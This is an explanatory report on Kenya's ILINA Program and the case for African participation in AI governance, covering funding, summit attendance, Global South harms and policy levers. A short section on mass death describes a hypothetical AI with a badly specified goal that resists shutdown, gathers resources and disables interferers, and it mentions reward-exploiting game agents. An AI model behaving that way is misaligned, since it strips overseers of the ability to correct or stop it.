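# The ILINA Program's case for African participation in AI governance

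## What is the ILINA Program, and how is its work supposed to make a difference?

The ILINA Program is a research and training programme in Nairobi, Kenya. It recruits students and recent graduates from across Africa, teaches them about the possible dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and pays some of them to research how to reduce those dangers. Cecil Abungu coordinates it. Abungu has an undergraduate law degree from Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's from Harvard, and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's profile *Cecil Abungu*.

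ILINA started in about 2022. In a call for applicants early in 2024, the ILINA Program (2024) wrote that it had run a seminar and a fellowship for the previous two years. That year's seminar lasted 12 weeks, and participants could attend in Nairobi or online. According to the One Health and Development Initiative's *Application Open for ILINA Fellowship 2024*, fellows attended the same sessions and had to keep at least five hours a week free for them. From September to November, they spent at least 20 hours a week on their own research project, with a mentor. ILINA paid each fellow 3,500 USD, or roughly 11 USD an hour for the minimum hours.

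The fellowship, now called the Junior Research Fellowship, has grown since. The listing *Junior Research Fellowship* describes a 2026 program with a stipend of 5,000 USD, seminars from April to June and project work from August to November. It has a governance track for graduates in the social sciences and humanities and a technical track for people who can program. In an undated proposal, probably from 2026, on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, ILINA sought enough money to pay each fellow 12,000 USD, plus travel to conferences. ILINA said it wanted to match what comparable fellowships pay.

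### The vocabulary

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including large-scale misuse and loss of human control. ILINA has tended to use the phrase for the worst cases. The *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a list of research questions for applicants, describes the "AI safety mission" as preventing "catastrophic or existential risks". A global catastrophic risk threatens serious damage to human wellbeing across the world, and an existential risk threatens human extinction or equally permanent ruin. Disaster could come through misuse, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen with an AI system's help, or through misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI.

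Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. ILINA's researchers write more often about "highly capable AI", a future technology. In the 2025 list, they define it as AI that can match or exceed people in "almost all cognitive tasks". Elsewhere they define it by economically valuable tasks.

The Global South broadly means the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but ILINA has changed its definition. The ILINA Program's *2024 ILINA Fellowship*, a list of questions on animal welfare, excluded only China. A year later, ILINA's AI governance list also excluded the "Asian Tigers", usually Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The definition affects any claim about influence, because a group that includes Singapore has more money and technical expertise than one without it.

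Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Developers commonly refine the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge which of its answers are better and the model is then trained further to give the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes an existing model's behaviour or skills. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks.

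### From animal welfare to African AI policy

ILINA originally covered much more than AI. In 2024 it sought fellows to work on AI governance, technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), animal welfare, or pandemics and biological risks. Its suggested animal welfare topics included how African countries might prevent intensive farming, attitudes to fish and insects, and how to present plant-based food to the public. For a 2024 public event, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Existential Risk Dialogues* described ILINA's purpose as "maximizing wellbeing today", preventing global catastrophes and securing a good long-term future. ILINA now describes itself as a platform for Africans to learn, do research and take action on AI safety.

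The AI agenda has also changed. The 2025 governance list has six entries. The first refers applicants to a collection of research ideas by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Others concern biological attacks and the use of existing law against catastrophic risk. Two are specific to ILINA's position: how to make Global South governments "more concerned about the existential risks" of highly capable AI, and how those governments and their citizens could steer its development towards safety. The wording of the question about concern implies that these governments worry too little, and the researcher's task is to find a way to persuade them.

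The next list, the ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, has a different emphasis. It is undated, but a fifth round would fit 2026 if the first was in 2022. It opens with African AI policymaking, on the ground that African officials increasingly see a need for AI policy of their own. Fellows might turn evaluation results, or data on AI's effects in African countries, into recommendations, or study how American policy and geopolitics limit what African governments can do. Two more of the seven areas are about the Global South: how the European Union's AI law will affect countries that borrow from it, and which dangers from frontier AI are specific to poorer countries. The remaining four (whistleblower protection, tests of how people could misuse AI, the law of AI agents, and liability for large-scale harm) could be studied at a law school or policy institute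 almost anywhere.

The word "existential" appears in three of the six entries for 2025 and nowhere in the later list. ILINA has kept the underlying aim, since it wants African policymakers to govern AI "in ways aligned with AI safety objectives". But it is easier for a fellow to help a ministry draft a policy it already wants than to have to convince the ministry first that AI could end civilisation.

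### The chain from training to lower risk

ILINA does not appear to have published a theory of change, which is a step-by-step account of how an organisation's activities are meant to produce the result it wants. The steps below are a reconstruction from ILINA's calls for applicants, research lists and Manifund proposal.

1. ILINA finds talented young Africans. It states this aim outright in the 2024 call.
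2. It trains and mentors them through the seminar and the fellowship. It states this too.
3. The fellows produce research. ILINA's stated wish, in the 2025 list, is for work that helps "decision makers" understand the risks or choose specific steps, and its examples of decision makers are governments, donors and other researchers.
4. Alumni move into influential posts. ILINA says that it helps people into leading organisations. That these posts carry influence over policy is an inference.
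5. The research and the alumni inform African governments and global debates. ILINA states the aim of guiding African policymakers, but its lists do not explain how a fellow's paper would reach an official or why the official would act on it.
6. The risk from advanced AI falls. ILINA states this as its goal. The causal link from better-informed African governments to safer AI is an inference from its questions about levers.

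ILINA's papers and its people could each make a difference without the other. A fellow's paper might shape a national AI strategy even if the fellow became a commercial lawyer, and another fellow might publish nothing of note but later negotiate for Kenya at a summit. Abungu has come closest to combining the two as a co-author of Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, which argues that African countries need their own experts before they can take a real part in governing AI.

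ILINA's emphasis also shifts with its audience. On Manifund, it emphasized careers, telling donors that talented Africans would learn about existential risk from AI "and then potentially do high-impact AI x risk work in future". The evaluator who approved the grant welcomed "more diverse fieldbuilding", meaning more kinds of people entering the field, and a supporter said he was betting on the founder, but neither mentioned a policy that ILINA had changed.

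### Placements and the pull abroad

To support its claims for the training, ILINA wrote that by 2024 alumni had gone on to GovAI's research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and the training programme of Animal Advocacy Africa. In the Manifund proposal it added, without giving names, that it had helped people "work at leading AI governance organizations". The three named destinations are all training schemes or fellowships, and one has nothing to do with AI. These places are good evidence that selectors elsewhere saw promise in ILINA's alumni, but they don't show that any government acted differently. Abungu has served as an adviser to the AI Futures Fellowship, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Cecil Abungu*, so a place there is a weaker sign of outside recognition than a place at GovAI.

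It is even harder to judge how much ILINA added. ILINA says it chooses its fellows carefully, and a graduate strong enough to win a place might have reached GovAI anyway. The 2024 call doesn't give the number of fellows in each round or the number who moved on to each destination, so a success rate can't be calculated. Costs suggest the programme's scale. The organisers of a similar fellowship in Cape Town, which counts ILINA among its partners, put the full cost of one fellow at about 20,500 USD in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. At that price, ILINA's largest documented funding recommendation, 369,000 USD in 2025, would pay for 18 people and leave nothing for staff research or events.

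With numbers that small, each departure matters. A critic can fairly object that ILINA uses scarce effort to find the most capable young Africans in the field, then helps them towards jobs at already strong institutions in Britain or the United States. Other African programmes treat this movement abroad as a goal. AI Safety Hub Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI* describes campus groups that serve as access points for applications to global programmes, and plans for formal ties with several of those programmes, including the fellowship scheme of the American AI company Anthropic. The Cape Town organisers instead bring mentors to the fellows, partly because visa rules keep many researchers out of programmes elsewhere. Their first round lasted three months and had 10 fellows, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and MIT, according to the Cooperative AI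 Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. ILINA's own fellowship is mostly remote, so nobody has to emigrate to take part, but the pull to move abroad comes after it ends.

The reply is that people abroad can raise African concerns where decisions about AI are made, and few of those decisions are made in Africa. Abungu's own career gives this some support, since Abungu coordinates a programme in Nairobi from Cambridge and publishes on what developing countries can do about catastrophic risk. But the reply holds only for alumni who keep working on such questions. A Kenyan researcher in London who studies how American companies should test their models may well reduce the risk from AI, which counts as a success under ILINA's ultimate goal, but African governments gain nothing in particular from that work. How serious the loss of talent is therefore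 depends on whether ILINA's purpose is to make AI safer by any route or to give Africans a say in how AI develops. Its documents support both readings.

### Funders and the agenda

ILINA's documented funding comes from foreign donors concerned about global catastrophe. The largest recorded sum appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund's evaluators advise Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, on grants. In 2025 they recommended 369,000 USD for ILINA, about 1 per cent of the round. ILINA had already been awarded an early grant of 210,000 USD. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), AI projects took 86 per cent of the round's money.

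The money reaches ILINA through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a US charity that handles funds on its behalf. The charity had received more than 7 million USD from Tallinn by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Tallinn's evaluators also recommended 756,000 USD for GovAI in the 2025 round. Tallinn thus supports ILINA, its US sponsor and GovAI, a prominent destination for ILINA's alumni.

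An earlier grant probably funded ILINA's beginnings. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended 294,000 USD for Abungu to organise a research fellowship for undergraduates and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. Open Philanthropy's notice does not name ILINA, but the description fits. The fellowship was to cover effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present choices.

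If donors pay for work on catastrophe, African researchers may study it for that reason, whatever their neighbours need. Critics of the wider field give reasons to worry about this. At a University of Cape Town webinar in June 2025, recounted in EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), the organisers set aside "existential threats to humanity" and asked whose safety was at stake. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* accepts that the global agenda's concerns are legitimate, but argues that far more ordinary systems already threaten livelihoods, such as credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance or automated welfare decisions that cannot be appealed.

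The record does not show that this happened at ILINA. ILINA narrowed its focus from animals, pandemics and AI to AI alone, which matches its donors' priorities, but interest in AI grew everywhere in those years. The 2025 recommendation was for general support, which is not tied to a topic, and 79,000 USD of it came from evaluators in a track devoted to fairness. The latest research list has moved towards African policymaking and away from the language of existential risk, the opposite of the change one would expect from donor pressure. Foreign money is also normal in this field. For example, Canadian and British public bodies fund the African AI safety hub described in the University of Cape Town's *About the Hub*. Abungu also co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), which takes a broader view of safety than ILINA's 2025 list does.

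ILINA's research list still has a limit. It invites fellows to gather data on AI's effects in African countries and to test for misuse in surveillance and healthcare. But when it asks them to map the dangers specific to the Global South, it wants particular attention to harms that "would not occur without frontier AI systems". A credit-scoring program that refuses loans to market traders doesn't need a frontier model, so it would probably fall outside that focus.

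## Why does ILINA say African countries have a stake in advanced AI?

ILINA's researchers argue that advanced AI would worsen problems many African countries already have, so these countries should try to shape the technology while companies are still building it. People who make this argument often also complain that Africans are missing from governments' discussions of AI safety. At a webinar in September 2025, Samuel Segun, Abungu's co-author on the African agenda for AI safety, said the continent's perspective had been "vitally missing", according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*. Attendance records support a weaker version of this complaint.

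### African countries at the summits and the UN

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. These African countries attended or signed:

| Summit | African countries | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 28 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | None | 10 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 27 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | 58 |
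| Delhi, February 2026 | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | 90 |

The number of African countries quadrupled between the first summit and the fourth, but their share hardly moved because the summits grew too. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, of which 3 (11 per cent) are African. The Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) lists 90, of which 12 (13 per cent) are African. African states make up 28 per cent of the UN's members. Only Kenya and Rwanda appear at all four summits. Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union Commission signed in Paris, according to the text released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), but neither country endorsed the Delhi declaration.

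At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared their ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. A day later, ministers from a wider group, including African ministers, signed a separate statement on safety, innovation and inclusion. No African leader signed the first text, which had the more lasting effect. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes both texts.

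Kenya was the only African member to join the network when it launched in San Francisco that November, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. It was still the only one when the network met in Seoul in 2026, according to the membership list from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). By then, the members had dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

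Kenya is in this network but has no AI safety institute of its own. Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that no African country had one. The closest equivalent is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched it that September, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). The hub belongs to a university, and no African government appears to have opened an institute by late 2026.

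Africans are better represented at the UN, where they hold eight of the 40 seats on its new scientific panel on AI, according to *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026). That is a fifth, close to Africa's share of the world's population. The panel assesses evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and governments and others can discuss how to respond at a second new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Representatives from Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya were also among the advisers to an earlier scientific assessment, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, according to Brookings.

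Neither UN body can make a company change a model. African groups also worry about who gets to speak. In its submission to the Dialogue, the African Observatory on Responsible AI said data labellers, content moderators and speakers of less-resourced languages were among those still missing. It asked for travel funding, meetings in African cities and a public record of whose input shaped the final decisions.

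Such a record would help because a list of signatories doesn't show who changed the text. The declarations did change from summit to summit. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and in Seoul ministers discussed AI systems that might evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. The Paris statement gave more space to inequality and help for developing countries, and cited the African Union's AI strategy. The Delhi declaration is mostly about affordable access, skills and economic growth. It doesn't mention catastrophe, and its initiatives are voluntary. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) praises the Delhi summit for showing how developing countries' concerns could be made central, but argues that the rush of AI events has marginalised many of their priorities.

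African governments may have helped bring about this change, but France and India, as hosts, had their own reasons for wanting it. Either way, the result is awkward for ILINA because the declaration with the most African endorsers contains the least about the disasters ILINA set out to prevent. Greater African participation may lead to more work on access and development without making anyone more careful with frontier models.

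### Do more countries need to be there?

There is a reasonable case for keeping AI governance meetings small, which Sumaya Nur Adan set out and answered in a GovAI post, *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Small groups of similar countries can agree faster, and most of the danger comes from the few countries with leading AI companies. Rules can also spread later. Many countries took inspiration from the European Union's data protection law, and a plan for a global minimum tax rate grew from talks among richer countries to cover more than 130.

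Adan's main argument is that AI capabilities spread. Many more countries will eventually be able to afford today's frontier capabilities, and a single careless one could endanger the whole world, for example by letting developers publish software that helps people design biological weapons. Adan expects countries to cooperate more readily later if they take part from the beginning, and warns that those shut out may join rival groups, such as the one China was forming on AI with the other BRICS countries. Excluded countries also have useful expertise, some of it from labelling the data that AI companies use. Finally, Adan argues that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it.

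The historical evidence for early inclusion is weaker than Adan suggests. Adan cites two failed agreements, on investment and counterfeiting, to show what exclusion can do. But the investment talks collapsed after France pulled out, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty, so rich countries were responsible for much of the failure. The tax and data protection examples also show that countries sometimes adopt rules they had little part in writing. The point about dangerous software is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. It is a reason to include any country where such tools could be developed or released, but not to have every country at every meeting. Adan accepts that the leading powers will sometimes need to talk alone.

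### What poorer countries stand to lose

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, gives the fullest account of this stake. Marie Victoire Iradukunda, who led the work with Abungu, is a former ILINA research fellow. The other co-authors were Raqda Sayidali, then an ILINA researcher, Duncan Cass-Beggs of CIGI, and Aquila Hassan of GovAI.

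ILINA expected highly capable AI to arrive in five to ten years, and described an AI agent that had ordered a pizza as a sign of what was coming. Agents can now do far more, which supports the forecast of AI's abilities. It is harder to establish whether those abilities would hurt poorer countries in the six ways ILINA describes.

ILINA's first concern is work. Many developing countries have relied on cheap labour, first in export factories and more recently in call centres and other online services. ILINA expects AI to take the online work first, as foreign companies bring it home and automate it. If robots become good enough at manual work, factory work could follow. Export income would fall, while most of the gains from AI would go to countries with better infrastructure and more skilled workers. Governments that already struggle to pay for health and education would then depend even more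 on richer ones.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu shares the worry. He argues that AI designed to replace labour is a greater threat where workers are plentiful and capital is scarce, according to Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025). The International Monetary Fund has warned that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries, CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* notes. These are forecasts rather than counts of African jobs already lost to AI. Cheap labour also gives some protection, because an employer saves less by automating a low-paid job. A call centre in Nairobi might outlast one in Manchester, at least until the software costs less than Kenyan wages. CSIS objects to treating the Global South as a single category, and the danger does vary by country. A country with a large outsourcing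 industry has more of this work to lose than one where most people farm.

### War and repression

Africa already has many wars. Abungu and colleagues cite about 31 conflicts involving African states in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons could make wars more likely by sparing the attacker's own soldiers, whose deaths often turn the public against a war. They could also let small groups with little training carry out large attacks, and make it harder to tell who was responsible. Automated systems could misread events and exchange fire before a person could intervene. Abungu and colleagues also fear that AI could guide people without specialist knowledge through making a biological weapon.

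Tombe and Kilungu respond to the objection that armed groups in poor countries won't have the skills or compute for such weapons. They argue that these groups won't need either, because foreign governments can supply the weapons, smugglers can bring them in, and fighters can adapt commercial drones. Recent wars support this. Tombe and Kilungu describe Ethiopia's use of Turkish drones in Tigray in 2020 and Mali's use of them in Kidal in 2024. In Sudan, both sides have used drones against each other and against civilians. Most of the systems in common use are only semi-autonomous, though, so these wars show how advanced AI weapons could reach Africa, but not how much deadlier those weapons would be.

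ILINA also expects AI to help repressive governments stay in power. By 1980, about 25 of 45 African countries had been through one-party or military rule. Many developing countries still have weak data protection, underfunded civil society groups and courts vulnerable to corruption. With highly capable AI, a government could run software agents indefinitely to watch its critics, censor them and send them personal threats. It could also use AI weapons to fire on crowds, which soldiers sometimes refuse to do. A ruler who no longer depends on soldiers is harder to remove.

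The mechanism is plausible, but the paper overstates how much the past determines what leaders do. It says leaders who follow repressive predecessors are "infinitely likely" to feel emboldened to act the same way. Yet it also describes a wave of democratisation since the 1970s, which could not have happened if the past constrained leaders that strongly.

Tombe and Kilungu describe how both sides used AI to spread their message during Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024. Networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags with AI-generated images, some of them meant to suggest that Russia was behind the protests. Developers on the protesters' side built a chatbot that explained the 300-page bill clause by clause, and activists used translation tools to reach people in many of Kenya's languages. The government also relied on older methods. It ordered an internet shutdown, and Kenya's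 human rights commission has recorded 82 detentions since that June. Nothing they describe suggests that the state needed AI to detain people.

### Manipulation and culture

Abungu and colleagues argue that people in developing countries would be easier for AI to manipulate, because they trust technology more and have had less schooling. A system that knows a user's personal details and talks like a friend could change the user's beliefs without them noticing. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, and report that 66 per cent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa could read in 2020, compared with a world average of 89 per cent.

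The paper's evidence for this is weaker than its evidence for war or repression. The literacy figures come from the website of a safari company's foundation. One of the four high-trust countries is China, which the paper excludes from the Global South. The link between schooling and manipulation relies on research about misinformation, including a study of false scientific claims. Someone who trusts AI because it is useful may still recognise when a chatbot is promoting a political opinion. People who cannot read are also less exposed to written chatbots, though spoken ones could reach them.

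ILINA's cultural argument is that if governments and businesses everywhere come to rely on advanced AI systems, their users may gradually adopt the values built into them. Developers now train models on text from the internet, where Western countries are over-represented, and then refine them with human feedback, which reflects the raters' values. Some developers have an AI system give the feedback instead, but people still write the principles it follows. ILINA cites research that found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave markedly more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the difference to human feedback.

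One possible remedy is to fine-tune a model on local data. ILINA replies that this would leave the model's deeper assumptions in place, because it is "exceedingly hard" to change what a model has learned to treat as wrong. It gives no evidence for this, and its own example suggests otherwise, since further training considerably changed the values in OpenAI's model. If feedback can make answers more secular, feedback from Kenyan or Senegalese raters could presumably shift them in a different direction. The obstacles would then be paying for that training and having control of the model. ILINA is more convincing when it argues that using AI to preserve an endangered language isn't enough, because a culture can survive and still be subordinate.

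### Mass death

The last harm could come from an AI system pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Developers cannot yet specify exactly what they want a system to do, and the people who rate its answers sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. Existing systems have won games by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. A far more capable system with a badly specified goal might resist being switched off, gather resources and disable anyone who could interfere. According to Abungu and colleagues, this would kill everyone in the worst case.

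Human extinction would kill Norwegians and Kenyans alike, so poorer countries are not especially vulnerable to it. ILINA argues that these deaths would be particularly unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained most from it, and that extinction would violate the duty to future generations found in many communities' traditions. Both points explain why Africans might resent the risk, but a Kenyan government already has reason enough to care because its citizens could die. For ILINA, extinction is also the harm that most clearly links African interests to the goal of preventing a global catastrophe. The other five harms would justify work on AI even if extinction were impossible.

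### The limits of national rules

The authors think domestic regulation alone would have limited effect. If people use highly capable AI over the internet, they can get around a ban with a virtual private network, which hides where a user is. Even China's firewall doesn't block everything. A government could try to slow down the computers that run the models, but it would struggle to identify the right data centres, and many would be in other countries. Regulators in poorer countries also lack money and expertise. To the authors' knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had investigated the use of AI in its society.

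That last claim was doubtful when they made it, and it doesn't hold now. In July 2024, five months before the paper appeared, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI models. It let the company resume at the end of August, after Meta promised to inform users and let them object. That order concerned training a model, which is arguably different from using one, but the African Observatory on Responsible AI also cites a South African inquiry into alleged racial discrimination by medical schemes that use AI.

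Brazil's case also weakens the wider argument about national rules. Meta has offices, advertisers and millions of users there, so it cannot avoid the authorities as one person with a private network can. The same is true of a bank that uses AI to assess loans in Nairobi, or a ministry that uses it to allocate benefits. Domestic law can reach these organisations even when it cannot reach the company that trained the model. But it can do little about a misaligned system in an American data centre, so the paper's argument is strongest for the last catastrophe it discusses.

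Enforcement is weak. More than a dozen African countries had adopted national AI strategies by April 2026, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026), but a strategy may not bind anyone. Kenya adopted one in 2025 but still relies on its 2019 Data Protection Act because it has no dedicated AI law, the International Science Council (2026) reports. Research ICT Africa reports that only 26.8 per cent of the states measured for the African agenda on AI safety showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.

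Abungu and colleagues therefore recommend that governments appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically and include its risks in national and regional policy. They also recommend that governments form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments to consider the effects on poorer countries. Researchers and civil society groups could also apply pressure.

The study groups would be cheap, and a country could start one without anyone's permission. But ILINA asks for help from the same governments that it fears will use AI to crush dissent. A ruler who wants better surveillance also has a stake in advanced AI, and may join a coalition to get access to it. Independent researchers and civil society are therefore more important than their brief mention in the paper suggests.

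Another difficulty for the coalitions is that the six harms give African governments reasons to want a say over frontier AI but no power to get it. Similarly, a low-lying island has a large stake in how much carbon large countries emit, but that alone doesn't let it close a power station. The paper urges African governments to use the "levers available" to them, but it doesn't explain why an American company or government would give way.

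## Can countries that do not build frontier AI influence it?

A year before the CIGI paper, ILINA researchers Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* that countries in the Global South have more power over AI than they seem to. They challenged the assumption, which they found in most work on catastrophic AI risk, that these countries can play only a marginal part in governing the technology. Most of that work concentrated on the United States, China and Europe.

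The ILINA Program gives four reasons why countries that do not build frontier AI could influence it. Some Global South countries could host the computers that train dangerous models, some have workers who help refine the models, and some have developers who could turn an open-weight model into a riskier one. These countries could also shape international rules, as they have in other fields. The first three reasons depend on how companies build AI, which has changed a great deal since 2023.

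The claims also mix two kinds of importance. If a dangerous model could emerge in a country, other governments have reason to care about that country's laws. But the country has bargaining power only if it controls something a foreign company or government needs.

### Hosting the computers

A government can set conditions on the use of chips in its country to train frontier models. The ILINA Program suggests that anyone using a state-owned supercomputer should have to report large training runs, and pause them if the model shows both significant capabilities and signs of misalignment. Private operators would have to check who their customers are and report large runs. Officials could inspect data centres at random and fine companies that failed to report.

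The main example was India, whose AIRAWAT supercomputer ranked 75th in the world in 2023 and where Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres. For Africa, the authors relied on an estimate that a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts (MW) to train the most capable models. They suggested that Amazon's South African site might qualify because a 10 MW solar farm supplies it, but the solar farm's size doesn't show how much power the site uses.

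Several South African sites now clear that threshold easily. Techpoint Africa's *Teraco builds Africa's largest standalone data centre* describes JB4, Teraco's 50 MW building near Johannesburg, as the continent's largest data centre on a single site. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) gives the capacity of Teraco's campuses. But frontier data centres have grown much larger, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

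| Site | Power (MW) |
|---|---|
| Minimum used in the 2023 paper | 10 |
| Teraco JB4, Johannesburg area | 50 |
| Teraco's Isando campus, Johannesburg area | 70 |
| All Teraco sites in South Africa | 189 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 946 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, United States | 1,037 |

New Carlisle has about 100 times the power of the 2023 minimum and 20 times that of JB4. Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the gap is far too large to be an error. It is also hard to close, because Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

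African data centre capacity is growing too. Teraco planned to add 40 megawatts at Isando in 2026, according to TechCentral's *Teraco to build JB7, a vast new data centre for AI workloads* (2024). The African Mirror reports that the American company Equinix has secured land for another 160 megawatts in South Africa. McKinsey expects demand across the continent to rise from about 0.4 gigawatts to between 1.5 and 2.2 gigawatts by 2030, according to the World Economic Forum. A single site that Microsoft plans in Wisconsin should reach nearly 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

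Countries outside the usual list can still gain influence by hosting data centers. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, contrasts Africa with the Gulf, where state money and cheap, reliable power have attracted projects such as a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. African governments could also write reporting rules before the largest projects arrive. Africa's current sites may run models for users or fine-tune them, and TechCentral reports that one Teraco building was designed to hold AI chips for large cloud companies. Rules for such sites could be useful, but they would not give a government control over frontier training.

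Even a country that succeeds in attracting AI companies may hesitate to use its power over them. The authors expect companies to build in the Global South partly because governments there are "a lot more desperate to attract investment" and will offer land and tax breaks. Such a government can't easily threaten surprise inspections while a company is still choosing a site. It has more leverage after the company has built there, though the company can build its next site elsewhere. The authors accept that American regulation would probably remain the main control on American companies, with host countries helping to enforce it.

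India's data is another source of leverage. The paper suggests that data protection laws could force companies to train some models in countries whose data they want. Brazil's 2024 order to Meta showed that a large market can make a company change its plans, but few African countries could apply the same pressure alone.

### Labelling the data

Some AI companies hire people in low-wage countries to rate answers for RLHF. The ILINA Program's main example is Sama, a company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. OpenAI hired Sama to label data for limiting biased and harmful outputs, and Sama paid Kenyan labellers about 13 to 16 USD a day. The ILINA Program proposes a higher minimum wage and more psychological support for these workers, and higher taxes on labelling companies. It argues that if no developer wants to release a badly misaligned model, making RLHF more expensive would make highly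 capable AI harder to build.

Higher pay would be good for the workers, but it is an odd way to slow down dangerous AI, because developers use RLHF partly to make models safer. If human feedback cost more, they could build fewer models, or build just as many with less feedback. The paper acknowledges that feedback from AI systems might replace people, although it expected humans to keep a major role.

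The cost would also be tiny. Suppose a developer relies on 1,000 labellers, each earning 16 USD a day for 250 days a year. Doubling their pay would add 4 million USD a year. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion USD on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than 4 million USD an hour.

Changing the assumptions doesn't help much. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend 50 billion USD on compute in 2026. Doubling the pay of 100,000 labellers would cost 400 million USD, or 0.8 per cent of that. The labelling company's overheads and profit would add to this cost, but they would have to be many times the wages to slow a frontier developer. Abungu and colleagues concede that rich companies might absorb the cost, in which case their proposals "may appear anodyne at best".

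They also expect the objection that no poor country would willingly tax an industry that employs its people. They answer that conditions on aid and loans could persuade one to do so. But it is hard to call this influence for the Global South, because the lender or donor would be applying the pressure while the labelling country would risk losing the jobs. If the donor is the United States, it could tax or regulate OpenAI directly.

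Kenyans still do this work. *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan workers who train and moderate AI systems, and their efforts to organise through the Data Labelers Association. But AI companies rarely disclose whom they hire, so it isn't clear how much of the labour behind frontier models is African.

Human labour as a whole may have become more important. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang argue that human data probably costs more than the computing needed to train a frontier model. If they are right, data workers as a group could have power over developers. However, they add that the work often requires experts, and the market has moved toward expert work. *Feeding the machine* describes a company that recruits more selectively than its rivals and pays around 30 USD an hour, nearly twice the maximum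 daily pay of Sama's Kenyan labellers.

Clients can also leave easily. In April 2026 Sama said it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. Less than two months before Meta's decision, newspapers had reported that Sama's workers were unhappy about having to watch explicit footage from Meta's smart glasses, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that Meta left because of the complaints, but any Kenyan minister considering a labelling tax would notice how quickly the jobs went.

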